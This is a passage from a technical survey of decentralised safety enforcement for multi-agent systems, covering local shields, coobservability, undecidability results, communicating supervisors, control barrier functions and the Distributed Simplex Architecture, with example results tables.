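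The second task, Flashlight, is harder. Agents see only adjacent cells and have to move at every step. An agent can turn on a light that lets the agents see each other up to five cells away for one step. It must then wait for the light to recharge. In this task, some states that look the same require different actions. The 2022 algorithm doesn't apply because the agents see different things, and the simple version fails. The SAT version finds a shield even without memory.

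The table gives the average discounted return on a six-by-six grid with random starts, over ten seeds.

| Recharge time | Separate shields, no memory | One past observation | Two past observations | Central shield | No shield | Violations without a shield, per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
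| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |

Agents with shields had no violations in any setting. Those without memory did badly when the light took long to recharge, because as soon as the light went out, their shields had to allow for a teammate being almost anywhere. An agent that remembers the last sighting can rule out most positions for a few more steps. With a recharge time of six, remembering two past observations raised the return from −23.8 to 62.9.

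Memory makes the shields harder to compute. For the six-by-six grid, which has two agents and only 2,400 states, the formula has about 15,000 variables without memory, 603,000 with one past observation and 25.8 million with two. Splitting the central shield took less than 0.1 seconds, 3 seconds and 273 seconds respectively.

On a ten-by-ten grid with a recharge time of two, agents with one step of memory averaged 57.2, compared with 16.9 for agents under the central shield. With a recharge time of four, the agents with memory averaged −55.1 and those under the central shield averaged 38.9. Melcer and colleagues suggest that separate shields can sometimes do better because a central shield may permit an action at one moment and block it at another, depending on something the agent can't see. To an agent that learns alone, the environment then seems to keep changing, whereas its own shield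 always responds to the same observations in the same way. This might also explain the advantage of separate shields in the earlier momentum task.

### Tracking every situation that fits the observations

An agent that remembers only a fixed number of past observations may have forgotten one it needs. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida instead give each agent a small state machine that tracks every situation consistent with all it has observed so far.

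The designers first describe safe behaviour for the whole group in a simple language. A description can require the next state to belong to a given set, choose between two continuations depending on the current state, repeat itself, or end in success or failure. A program turns the description into a global shield, a finite machine that reads the state and outputs one mask for each agent. If the safe joint actions don't form a rectangle, the program picks a rectangle within them that contains as many joint actions as possible.

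The program then projects the global shield to a local machine for each agent. A local machine can't read the state, so it keeps a set $b$ of global situations that might be the true one. After each observation, it moves every situation in $b$ forward and drops those that don't fit. The agent's mask contains the actions that its masks in all the remaining situations have in common:

$$M_i(b) = \bigcap_{g \in b} M_i(g).$$

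If an agent considers two situations possible, and its masks allow {stay, left} in one and {left, up} in the other, it may only go left. If the masks are {stay} and {left}, no action is allowed in both situations. Tracking which situations are possible can take a lot of computation, because a global shield with $m$ situations has up to $2^m$ possible sets of them.

The smallest example has two blind agents. Their observations never change, so a mask based only on the current observation would have to be the same at every step. However, the designers know where the agents start, and their description lists three sets of states for the group to pass through in order, ending with both agents at their targets. Because each step has only one possible outcome, an agent can follow the plan by counting steps. Yang and Yoshida checked this example with the model checker PRISM, a program that calculates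 probabilities in such models. In the worst case over all policies, the probabilities of a collision and of running out of permitted actions were both zero.

### Zero collisions and frequent shield failure

The blind agents succeed because their starting positions and every later move are known. Yang and Yoshida also tested randomly generated grids, with agents that see other agents and obstacles within a radius $R$ and know roughly the direction of their target. Two agents collide when they end a step in the same cell.

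They compared two shields. The cautious one has one rule for every situation, "the next state must be safe", and often forces agents to stay where they are. The permissive one treats each combination of the agents' observations as a separate case, so its masks can be larger. All agents picked at random from their permitted actions. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome.

| Agents and grid | $R$ | No shield: collision | No shield: targets reached | Cautious shield: targets reached | Permissive shield: targets reached | Permissive shield: shield failure |
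|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on 4×4 | 0 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.046 | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| 2 on 4×4 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.055 | 0.906 | 0 |
| 2 on 4×4 | 2 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.051 | 0.929 | 0 |
| 3 on 3×3 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.292 | 0.363 |
| 3 on 4×4 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.256 | 0.414 |
| 3 on 4×4 | 2 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.533 | 0.022 |

Neither shield allowed a collision in any setting, and the cautious shield never failed. For two agents under the permissive shield, seeing one cell away raised the success rate from 0.295 to 0.906, and seeing a second cell away added little. Three agents needed to see two cells away, which reduced shield failures from 0.414 to 0.022 compared with seeing one. The four-by-four grids are crowded, with nine obstacles and only seven free cells.

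A shield failure means that a local machine can't offer any set of actions that is certain to be safe. The run counts as a failure rather than a collision, but a real robot would still have to do something next, so the safety guarantee covers the run only up to the first failure. A deterministic guarantee for the whole run also requires every agent to have a permitted action at every step, which Melcer and colleagues check before the system starts.

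Telling an agent to stay put after a failure might not solve the problem, because a teammate's mask may let the teammate enter the agent's cell on the assumption that the agent will leave.

A shield that never fails must exist in this environment, because no two agents can end up in the same cell if they all stay put, whatever the state. The permissive shield can still fail because it picks the largest rectangle in each situation, and these rectangles may not have an action in common. Choosing the rectangles together, as the SAT method does, would avoid empty masks here. Yang and Yoshida list combining the two methods as future work.

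The success rates are for agents that move at random, so they measure how much the shields permit rather than how well trained agents would do. In a further test with two agents on a three-by-three grid, agents reached their targets most often when they had the permissive shield, whether they learned with it or received it after training, and they had no collisions or shield failures. Agents trained with the cautious shield did only slightly better than random ones.

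### Some agent must know when to block

Both methods start with safe joint behaviour and try to find local rules that produce it. Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, has an exact test for whether local rules can reproduce a given behaviour. The theory describes systems in which events happen one at a time. Each agent, called a supervisor, sees some of the events and can block some of them. If several supervisors can block an event, it happens only if they all allow it.

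The test is coobservability. Whenever an event must be blocked, some agent able to block it must know that it has to. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, give the formal definition. Let $K$ be the set of permitted event sequences, including all their beginnings, and let $P_i(s)$ be the part of sequence $s$ that agent $i$ sees. Suppose $s$ is permitted and event $\sigma$ could come next but must not. Then some agent $i$ that can block $\sigma$ must satisfy

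$$s'\sigma \notin K \quad \text{for every } s' \text{ with } P_i(s') = P_i(s).$$

This agent can safely block $\sigma$, because no permitted sequence that looks the same to it continues with $\sigma$.

An example adapted from the paper shows how the test can fail. A train enters a yard on the left, middle or right track, after which an exit gate may open. Opening the gate is dangerous only if the train is on the middle track. Signal box 1 detects trains only on the left track, and signal box 2 detects them only on the right. Either box can keep the gate shut.

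If the train is on the middle track, neither box detects it. Box 1's readings would be the same if the train were on the right track, where the gate should be free to open. Likewise, box 2's readings would be the same if the train were on the left track. Neither box can determine from its own readings that it has to block, so the rule is not coobservable. Their combined readings are enough, since a train that neither box detects must be on the middle track. A central controller connected to both could therefore apply the rule.

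Suppose the designers accept a stricter rule, under which the gate may open only for a train on the right track. This rule is coobservable because box 2 can keep the gate shut unless it detects the train there, and box 1 never has to block anything.

The result also depends on how the system combines the boxes' decisions. Suppose the gate stays shut by default and either box can open it. Box 1 opens it for trains on the left track, box 2 opens it for trains on the right track, and neither opens it for a train in the middle, so the boxes can enforce the original rule without communicating. Cai and colleagues call the condition for this arrangement disjunctive coobservability, and neither version of coobservability implies the other. Designers may therefore be able to make a rule enforceable by changing how the agents' decisions combine, without adding a sensor.

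Cai and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem by Rudie and Wonham on when supervisors can produce exactly the behaviour $K$ while always leaving the system able to complete its task. Coobservability is one of the necessary conditions. The others concern the system rather than what the agents observe. For example, events that no supervisor can block must never lead out of $K$.

### Why there may be no single best solution

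With the original gate, which either box can keep shut, the rules "open only for the right track" and "open only for the left track" are both coobservable, but neither permits everything the other does. Combining them gives the original rule, which isn't coobservable. The yard therefore has two best solutions, but no single solution that permits everything either of them does.

Central shields don't have this problem because the union of all safe shields is itself safe. The two trains at the single-track section also had two equally good sets of masks, but that conflict arose because both trains chose at the same moment. In the yard, only one event can happen at a time, and the conflict comes entirely from what each box can observe.

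Cai and colleagues propose a stricter condition, relative coobservability, that does have a single most permissive solution. It requires every agent able to block an event to reach the right decision from its own view, so the agents never disagree. In the yard, box 1 can't distinguish the middle track from the right one, so the gate can't open for trains on the right. Box 2 rules out the left track in the same way, so the gate never opens. This unique solution is less permissive than either of the two it replaces, and for some problems it is empty even when coobservable solutions exist.

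The new condition permits more than an older one, conormality, in an example with two vehicles that travel along the same track and must never occupy the same section. If vehicle 2 is in section 3 and vehicle 1 has entered section 1, supervisor 1 has to keep vehicle 1 out of section 2, because nothing could stop it from rolling on into section 3. Supervisor 1 can't observe vehicle 1 entering section 2, but it can block the move. Conormality rules this out because it doesn't let supervisors block events they can't observe. The algorithm for the new condition always finishes, though its running time can grow exponentially with the number of states in the specification.

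### Checking a solution and searching for one

Designers who already have a finite local machine for each agent can check the machines by running them together with a finite model of the environment and looking for a reachable collision or an empty mask. They can also test whether a given behaviour is coobservable. Cai and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for this test, while *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and therefore probably intractable, in general. The results are compatible because the polynomial-time algorithm assumes a fixed number of agents and the hardness result lets the number grow.

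Finding a solution with a fixed amount of memory is harder, but the search is still finite. An agent with five actions has 31 non-empty masks, so with ten possible observations it has $31^{10}$ possible shields, about 820 trillion. A program could in principle try them all for every agent, but a SAT solver can often find an answer much faster.

The remaining problem is to decide whether any solution exists, with no limit on memory. In many settings this is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every input. It follows that there is no general formula for how much memory is enough, because a program could then settle the question by searching up to that limit. If a search with three steps of memory finds nothing, a solution with four steps might still exist.

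### When no algorithm can decide

Pnueli and Rosner proved the best-known result of this kind in 1990. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) describes the setting as two processes with separate inputs and outputs and no link between them. The requirement can be any formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) about those inputs and outputs. LTL can express "eventually" as well as "always", so it covers more than safety properties. Pnueli and Rosner also found an algorithm for chains of processes where information flows only one way.

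The usual proof uses two processes. The environment signals each one to start writing out the steps of a computer program, and neither can observe when the other started. The requirement compares their outputs, so they are guaranteed to meet it only if both write out the program's true steps. Whether suitable processes exist then depends on whether the program eventually stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

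*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) identifies exactly which networks of processes have this problem. It considers finite-state processes that run in step and communicate through shared variables. A network has an information fork if two processes whose programs are still to be found each receive information from the environment that the other can't fully work out. An algorithm can decide whether each requirement can be met on a network if and only if the network has no information fork.

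| Network | Can an algorithm decide every requirement? |
|---|---|
| Two independent processes with separate inputs | No |
| The same, but one process also receives the other's input | Yes |
| One-way chain or one-way ring | Yes |
| Two-way ring of five processes | No |
| Two-way ring of four processes | Yes |
| Two-way ring of five, with the program of one suitable process already fixed | Yes |

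Without a fork, the processes can be ordered from best to worst informed, and each can predict what the less informed ones will do. The algorithm finds their programs one at a time in this order. The negative result already holds for LTL and for CTL, a logic that describes branching futures. The algorithm also handles the more expressive µ-calculus. Checking a network for forks is quick.

A particular task can be solvable despite an information fork. The platoon has forks because each car sees a gap that the others don't, yet the cars have safe shields. The theorem only rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every requirement on such a network.

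Restricting the requirement can make the synthesis problem decidable. In *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013) consider simple safety rules that must hold at every step and relate each step only to the next. The problem then becomes decidable for some networks with forks, including star-shaped ones in which the processes receive separate inputs. It remains undecidable for networks with a structure they call an information fork-meet, so limiting the requirement to safety is not enough in general. Gastin, Sznajder and Zeitoun (2009) study requirements that mention only inputs and outputs, not the messages in between. For a class of well-connected networks, the problem is then decidable exactly when the outputs can be ordered by how much information about the inputs they depend on.

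Tripakis (2001; journal version 2004), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proves a related result for observers that only watch. The possible runs and the good runs each form a regular language, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise it. As Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) describe the problem, each observer records the events it sees and sends its whole record to a coordinator, which must decide whether the run was good. Suppose observer 1 sees only event $a$ and observer 2 sees only event $b$. If $ab$ is good and $ba$ is bad, the coordinator can't decide, because it receives the same two records for both runs.

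An algorithm can determine whether such a confusion exists when there is one observer, but Tripakis shows that no algorithm can do so in general for two or more. A program could compare longer and longer pairs of runs and would eventually find any confusion that exists, but if there were none it might never stop. Tripakis uses this result to prove that a related decentralised control problem is also undecidable.

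*Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) reports that the existence of supervisors that enforce a safety rule is decidable, but becomes undecidable if they must also let the system finish its task. The first case is simple because supervisors are safest when they block every event they can, so it is enough to check whether doing that is safe. Moving cars don't have this option because each car must do something at every step. Some problems can be solved only if supervisors exchange messages, as Komenda and Masopust note in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control*.

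Letting agents remember everything and share it whenever they interact doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* (2021) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether such agents have a winning strategy when each runs at its own pace.

A fixed mission length makes the problem decidable, because each agent then has only a finite number of possible histories. But that number grows quickly. An agent with two possible observations at each step has 2,046 possible histories over ten steps. If it chooses between two actions after each history, it has $2^{2046}$ possible rules.

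## What can agents guarantee if they sense or message only their neighbours?

Silent agents can't solve some problems that they could solve with one extra fact. In the train yard, box 2 could apply the original rule if box 1 reported trains on the left track. Collisions involve only agents that are close together, so a robot at one end of a warehouse has little need to know the position of a robot at the other. Several arrangements between a central controller and complete silence therefore share only some information. Agents exchange selected messages in some of them and only observe their neighbours in others.

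### Sharing planned paths

Raju and colleagues put a program called an enforcer on each agent. Agents within $d$ steps of each other belong to the same communication group, as do agents connected by a chain of agents, each within $d$ steps of the next. Group members share their planned paths for the next $\ell$ steps. If two plans conflict, the agent with the lower priority looks for a new path.

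In one example, a blue agent plans to move three cells left and a green agent plans to move three cells down, and both would enter the same cell at step two. Blue has the lower priority, so it takes a detour and arrives after five steps instead of three, while green keeps its plan.

The enforcer finds a detour by searching a graph of cells and times that excludes any cell a higher-priority agent will occupy at that time. If no path leads to the goal, the agent takes any single safe step. If no step is safe, it finds the nearest free cell and makes each agent along the way move one cell towards it. Only the highest-priority agent never has to make way. In a simulation of nine agents packed into a three-by-three square, the middle agent got out this way once it had the highest priority.

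With fixed priorities, the lowest-priority agent might have to give way forever. Raju and colleagues avoid this by having each pair of agents keep two flags, one for each agent. An agent that reaches its goal sets its flag and then gives way to the other until that agent has also reached its goal. Both flags then return to zero. They prove that each of $n$ agents completes its current stretch of up to $\ell$ steps within $n^2\ell$ steps. This bound is loose, since it allows up to 300 steps for a three-step trip when there are ten agents.

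The proofs assume that every agent can stay in place and that the map remains connected if any one link is removed. Under these conditions, the enforcers can keep the agents safe whenever a central shield that intervenes for at most $\ell$ steps at a time could. On a five-by-five grid with two agents, enforcers that looked one step ahead behaved exactly like a central shield.

Each search is small, but the agents may have to search one after another. With 60 agents that all interfered with one another, each search took 1.7 seconds and the whole repair took 102 seconds. This would be too slow for most moving robots, unless they can stop and wait.

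### When safe groups make a safe system

Raju and colleagues restrict their method to "local" safety properties, which hold for the whole system whenever they hold within every communication group. "At most five robots in the building may carry fuel" is not local, because two separate groups could each have five robots carrying fuel. "No two agents occupy the same cell" is local only if agents in different groups are too far apart to collide before they can communicate.

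Two agents in different groups are at least $d+1$ steps apart, and the distance between them can shrink by two in each step. If $d=1$, they might be two cells apart and both move into the cell between them without having exchanged a message. If $d=2$, they are at least three cells apart, so they are still in different cells after one step. They are then close enough to communicate, and both can stop if necessary. In general, keeping agents at least $m$ cells apart requires

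$$d \ge m+1,$$

provided that the groups update at every step and messages arrive at once.

The rule against sharing a cell also allows two agents in neighbouring cells to swap places, although real robots would collide on the way. The method checks positions one step at a time, so it can't forbid a swap directly, but a larger minimum distance prevents it. In a simulation with eight agents, Raju and colleagues required them to stay at least two cells apart, so they were never close enough to swap. By the formula above, this rule needs a range of at least three.

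### Correcting a joint event

Many safety rules don't involve paths. *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021) gives two algorithms that work for any formula in linear temporal logic. Each component has an enforcer that can read and change only that component's variables. Whenever the components produce a joint event, the enforcers check it and, if necessary, correct it before it takes effect.

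They first rewrite the rule as a list of alternatives, each separating what must be true now from what must be true later. For example, "the pump runs until the tank is full" becomes "either the tank is full now, or the pump is running now and the same rule applies from the next step". The enforcers then need to check only the present parts. The future parts of the alternatives that are still possible become the rule for the next step.

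Gallay and Falcone's example is a crossroads with four traffic lights, where exactly two opposite lights must be green. Lights 1 and 3 face each other, as do lights 2 and 4. Suppose the system tries to turn lights 1, 2 and 4 green. The best correction is to turn light 1 red.

In the first algorithm, the enforcers explore every possible correction. Enforcer 1 lists both settings of its light, along with how many changes each setting involves and what it would require of the other lights. It sends this list to enforcer 2, which adds both settings of its own light and deletes the combinations that can no longer satisfy the rule. After enforcer 4 has done the same, two candidates remain. Making lights 1 and 3 green takes three changes, while making 2 and 4 green takes one. Enforcer 4 sends the list to all the others, and each picks the candidate with the fewest changes.

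In the second algorithm, each enforcer decides before it passes anything on. Enforcer 1 can leave its light green without breaking the rule, so it does. Enforcer 2 must then turn its light red, enforcer 3 must turn its light green, and enforcer 4 must turn its light red. The result is safe, but it takes three changes instead of one.

Both algorithms need at most $2(n-1)$ messages per step for $n$ enforcers, or six for the four lights. The log of candidates passes through every enforcer once, and the last one then informs all the others. The algorithms differ much more in message size. In the first, the log can double with every variable, so 20 variables can give more than a million candidates. In the second, each message contains only one candidate. Rewriting the formula can take exponential time in both algorithms.

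Gallay and Falcone prove that both algorithms block every bad prefix and leave an event unchanged if it doesn't break the rule. The first algorithm also always makes the smallest possible correction to the current event. They had not yet implemented either algorithm, so the paper has no measured running times.

These guarantees assume that every variable in the rule belongs to an enforcer that can set it to any value. This is realistic for a traffic light but not for a variable such as "the car has stopped". The enforcers can wait until the last moment because they can always correct the next event, whereas a car heading for a cliff has to brake earlier. The algorithms are therefore best suited to software, signals and valves. The algorithms also enforce only the safety part of a formula, so a rule such as "light 2 eventually turns green" never forces them to turn the light green.

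The method removes the central controller, but any enforcer may still have to contact any other, not just its neighbours.

### Sharing only the events that matter

Agents can often manage with far less communication. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* shows that supervisors can make a rule coobservable by telling each other about selected events. A rule is coobservable if, whenever an event must be blocked, at least one supervisor able to block it knows to do so.

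In an example from the paper, supervisor 1 observes and controls events $a$ and $c$, and supervisor 2 observes and controls $b$ and $d$. Event $c$ is allowed after $ab$ but not after $ba$. Supervisor 1 observes a single $a$ in both cases, so it can't determine whether to block $c$. Supervisor 2 can't distinguish the two cases either, and it doesn't control $c$. If supervisor 2 reports every $b$, supervisor 1 can distinguish $ab$ from $ba$ and block $c$ only after $ba$. Supervisor 1 doesn't have to report anything to supervisor 2.

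Sharing every event would always work, but it would give every supervisor a central controller's view. Finding the smallest sufficient set of events to share is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a sufficient set, though not necessarily the smallest.

Choosing who receives each event also helps. In another example, four supervisors each see two of six events. If all four must receive the same shared events, they need ten additional event feeds. But one event matters to both pairs of supervisors, while two others matter only within a pair. Sending each event only where it is needed reduces the ten feeds to four.

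Once the designers have chosen what to share, they can compute each supervisor separately, and for safety rules the combined behaviour is always coobservable. The method assumes that a supervisor that observes a blockable event can either block it or send a message to one that can, so supervisors may have to share some decisions as well as observations.

The resulting supervisors may still permit less than a central one, but the paper gives conditions under which they permit just as much. For instance, they do so if together they see every event, the system and the rule both split exactly along the chosen sets of events, and every shared event can be blocked. The example with the shared event $b$ meets these conditions.

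Even selective sharing can become complicated when there are many supervisors. *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control* (Komenda and Masopust, 2014) divides supervisors into groups, each with its own coordinator. Supervisors communicate only within their group and only through its coordinator, which also takes account of events shared between groups. On a railway, for example, each station could have a coordinator that relays local events, and the few that affect more than one station, to the signal boxes there.

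This arrangement has a single most permissive solution, because combining two valid solutions gives another valid one. The yard had no such solution for its two boxes. The solution is the most permissive only among those of this form, and supervisors arranged differently might permit more.

### Control barrier functions

The methods so far treat behaviour as a sequence of separate steps or events. For vehicles, whose speeds and positions change continuously, designers often use control barrier functions instead. A control barrier function $h$ gives each state $x$ a number that is zero or positive in the states from which the system can be kept safe, and negative elsewhere. Suppose the state changes according to

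$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $u$ is the action, such as an acceleration. The action then also determines how fast $h$ rises or falls. An action is permitted if

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate of change of $h$. Far from the edge of the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If every state has a permitted action and the controller always chooses one, a system that starts with $h \ge 0$ stays there (given mild conditions on smoothness).

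A robot drives towards a wall and can choose its speed directly. Let $h$ be its distance to the wall in metres, and let $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ be its maximum approach speed in metres per second. At four metres the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at one metre at up to 0.5. The limit falls to zero at the wall, so the robot never hits it.

The set where $h \ge 0$ corresponds to a shield's winning region, and the permitted actions correspond to its mask. The controller only has to check an inequality at each step instead of looking up a state in a large table. But someone first has to find a suitable function $h$, which is difficult for complicated systems.

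### Splitting a shared limit

Now suppose that two robots drive towards each other. Let $h$ be the gap between them beyond some minimum distance, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be their speeds towards each other. The gap shrinks at a rate of $v_1+v_2$, so the barrier condition becomes $v_1+v_2 \le \alpha(h)$. More generally, a safety limit that involves two agents often has the form

$$a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 \le b,$$

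in which $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ depend on the current state. Neither agent can check this limit without knowing the other's action. However, the designers can choose two numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$ that add up to $b$ and require

$$a_1u_1 \le b_1 \quad \text{and} \quad a_2u_2 \le b_2.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives the original one, so if each agent keeps its own limit, the pair is safe.

The reverse does not hold. If two agents split $b=2$ equally, each term can be at most 1. Terms of 2 and 0 are also safe, but the equal split forbids them. A central optimiser could allow them, so that one robot drives at full speed while the other waits.

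This is the same loss as with two trains and one section of track, because separate limits can only describe a rectangle of actions. If neither robot can reverse, the original limit permits a triangle of speed pairs of area $b^2/2$. The split permits a rectangle of area $b_1b_2$, which is largest when the shares are equal and then covers half the triangle. Setting $b_1=2$ and $b_2=0$ would allow speeds of 2 and 0, but robot 2 could then never approach robot 1, which again amounts to giving one agent the right of way.

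### The Distributed Simplex Architecture

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses barrier functions and equal splits to protect a group whose ordinary controllers have not been proven safe. It builds on the Simplex architecture, in which a system normally runs an advanced controller that performs well, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified baseline controller whenever the advanced one might cause a violation. The original design suits a single agent or a group with a central controller. In the distributed version, every agent has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module, and some agents can use their baseline controllers while others do not.

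An agent needs to know the states of its neighbours, which it can sense or receive by message, but not what they are about to do. For robots that must stay a distance $d_{\min}$ apart, the barrier function is

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{4\bar a\,(\|p_i-p_j\|-d_{\min})} - \Delta v.$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the robots' positions, $\bar a$ is their maximum acceleration, and $\Delta v$ is their closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed at which they can still avoid a violation by both braking as hard as possible. For example, with $\bar a = 5$ and $d_{\min} = 2$, two robots 3 units apart may approach each other at up to about 4.5 units per second.

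In every control period, each agent does the following:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the agent's barrier functions over the coming period, assuming that the neighbours do the worst they can.
3. If any barrier function could become negative, the baseline controller takes over. It considers only actions within the agent's half of every shared limit, and picks the one that makes the barrier functions rise fastest, giving the most weight to those closest to zero.
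4. The advanced controller regains control once the barrier functions would stay positive for several periods even if all the agents, including this one, did their worst.

The last step has a stricter test than the second so that agents don't keep switching back and forth.

The safety proof considers each pair of neighbours. If at least one of them is using its advanced controller, its decision module has already allowed for anything the other might do. If both are using their baseline controllers, each keeps to its half of the limit, so together they stay within it. Either way, the pair is still in a safe state at the next period, and the same argument applies again.

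For this to work, the group must start in a safe state, all agents must update at the same moment, and every baseline controller must always have a permitted action. The agents also have to sense their neighbours accurately, and far enough away. With a top speed of $\bar v$ and a control period of $\eta$, the sensing range $r$ must satisfy

$$r > 2\bar v\eta + \frac{\bar v^2}{\bar a} + d_{\min}.$$

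The first term is the distance that two robots just outside each other's range can close during one period. The second is the distance they then need to brake.

The proof also doesn't account for two approximations. First, the theorem behind barrier functions requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but a baseline controller chooses a new action only once per period, and the proof doesn't limit how much can change in between. Second, the decision module predicts the barrier functions with a truncated Taylor series. Mehmood and colleagues note that the remaining error can be bounded, but leave this to future work. The guarantee would be fully deterministic only if the architecture included a safety margin for both approximations.

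### When the baseline controller has no safe action

The hardest condition to ensure is that a permitted action always exists. When robots approach each other quickly, $b$ becomes negative, and the shared limit requires them to brake. Suppose a robot stands between two others that are driving towards it from opposite sides, and the middle robot and each outer robot must together produce a braking acceleration of 2. An equal split requires the middle robot to accelerate away from both others at 1, which is impossible. If the outer robots can brake at 2, the equal split causes the failure, because a central controller could have them do all the braking.

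In simulations with 15 robots, this problem never arose. The advanced controller was a standard flocking rule, which makes each robot steer towards its neighbours, match their velocity and avoid crowding them. Over 100 runs of 50 seconds each, robots with only the flocking rule came too close to each other, and only the last eight seconds were free of violations in every run. With the architecture added, there were no violations, and the baseline controllers were in control only 3.4% of the time. Robots that used only the baseline controller drifted apart instead of staying in a flock.

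With 30 robots, the baseline controllers sometimes ran out of permitted actions. To make this rarer, Mehmood and colleagues added a second condition for switching to the baseline controller. Each agent calculates how far all its limits could be tightened while still leaving it at least one action, and switches early if this margin drops below a threshold. Each row of the table covers 100 runs.

| Switching rule | Runs with a collision | Baseline states with no permitted action | Time under baseline control |
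|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 0.0196% | 4.79% |
| Threshold of 15 | 1% | 0.0005% | 6.80% |
| Threshold of 30 | 0% | 0% | 9.38% |

Under the original rule, the baseline controllers had no permitted action in only about one in 5,000 of the states where they were in charge, yet more than a quarter of the runs had a collision. Even rare exceptions to a proof's conditions can therefore lead to collisions in many runs when the group is large. With the higher threshold, there were no collisions in 100 runs, and the drawback was modest. But that result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3% of runs, and there is no proof that the threshold always leaves the baseline controller a permitted action.

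Two other case studies had no violations either. Eight rovers on collision courses kept a safe distance while each passed through four waypoints. In a small power network, four inverters kept their voltages within limits that they exceeded without the architecture. The voltage limits apply to each inverter separately, so this last study doesn't test splitting. None of the experiments includes a central optimiser, so they don't show how much the equal split reduces performance.

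### Late messages, lost messages and sensing errors

These guarantees assume that agents receive correct information on time. Whether the guarantees remain deterministic in a real network depends mainly on firm limits on delay and error and on a safe fallback, as it does with a central controller.

Raju and colleagues' model has no message delay, and their experiments use shared memory in place of a network. If messages can be up to $k$ steps late, two agents may each take another $k$ steps before they hear of each other, so the required range becomes

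$$d \ge m+1+2k.$$

For simple collision avoidance, a one-step message delay raises the required communication range from two cells to four. Agents already in contact also need to wait to follow a new path until the others have received it. With these changes, a deterministic guarantee is still possible for agents that can safely stand still while they wait. If any number of messages in a row can be lost, no finite range is enough, because two agents could meet without ever hearing from each other.

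In Gallay and Falcone's algorithms, the system doesn't produce another event until the enforcers have finished with the previous one. A late message therefore only delays the system, but a lost one could stop it. Traffic lights can stay as they are while the system waits, so the rule still holds, although traffic may not move.

For supervisors that share events, a late message can be worse than a lost one. Suppose that $b$ happens before $a$, so that $c$ is forbidden, but the report of $b$ reaches supervisor 1 only after it has observed $a$. The supervisor treats the order as $ab$ and allows $c$, which violates the rule. If the report never arrives, the supervisor observes only $a$. It then blocks $c$, which is not allowed after $a$ alone, and the system remains safe. Adding the time of each event to its report would solve the problem of late messages, as long as the supervisors' clocks agree,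 because supervisor 1 would block $c$ until the report arrived and could then work out the true order.

The Distributed Simplex Architecture can work without messages, but it depends on accurate sensing. The flocking experiments used a sensing range of 4, a top speed of 2.5 and a control period of 0.1 seconds. At that speed and period, the formula in the safety proof requires a range of more than 3.75. If a robot could miss one reading, two robots might approach each other unseen for another period. This would raise the requirement to 4.25, more than the range used in the experiments, and the proof would no longer apply.

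A larger margin can handle errors of limited size. Suppose two robots measure a distance of 3, but the true distance could be 0.2 less and the true closing speed 0.3 more than they measure. The robots have to assume the worst, so the highest measured closing speed they can accept falls from about 4.5 to 3.7. The baseline controller has to calculate its limits from the same worst-case values. This makes the robots more cautious but can preserve a deterministic guarantee. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as models of sensor noise often assume, they have no upper limit. Any finite margin then leaves some chance of a violation, so the guarantee can only be probabilistic.

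## What makes each kind of guarantee fail?

A safety margin can cover a sensing error of known size, but not an event that the designers left out of their model. A wrong model invalidates the guarantee under both decentralised execution and centralised control. The proofs also assume that every agent keeps to its permitted actions, that a central controller replies in time, and that no agent receives contradictory orders. How these assumptions fail depends on where the checks take place.

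### Events missing from the model

Melcer and colleagues went through several faulty models of tasks as simple as two agents on a grid. A model can be faulty, for example, because it leaves out walls. Suppose the orange agent is directly to the right of the blue agent, and the model records only their relative position. If both try to move right, their relative position stays the same according to the model, so the shield permits the move. But if there is a wall to the right of orange, orange stays where it is and blue runs into orange.

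The designers can repair this model by adding the missing outcome, that any move may fail. The shield then stops blue from following directly behind orange, even where there is no wall. This rules out some safe behaviour, but the shield now works on maps the designers have never seen. Melcer and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have to be complete, as long as it captures every sequence of labels and actions that can occur.

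Let $f$ map each real state to a state of the model. This condition requires that if a real step can lead from $s$ to $s'$ under joint action $a$, the model also allows a step from $f(s)$ to $f(s')$ under $a$. It also requires that $f$ never map an unsafe state to one that the model treats as safe. Every unsafe real execution then has an unsafe counterpart in the model. Since the shield rules out all unsafe executions in the model, it also rules out all unsafe real executions.

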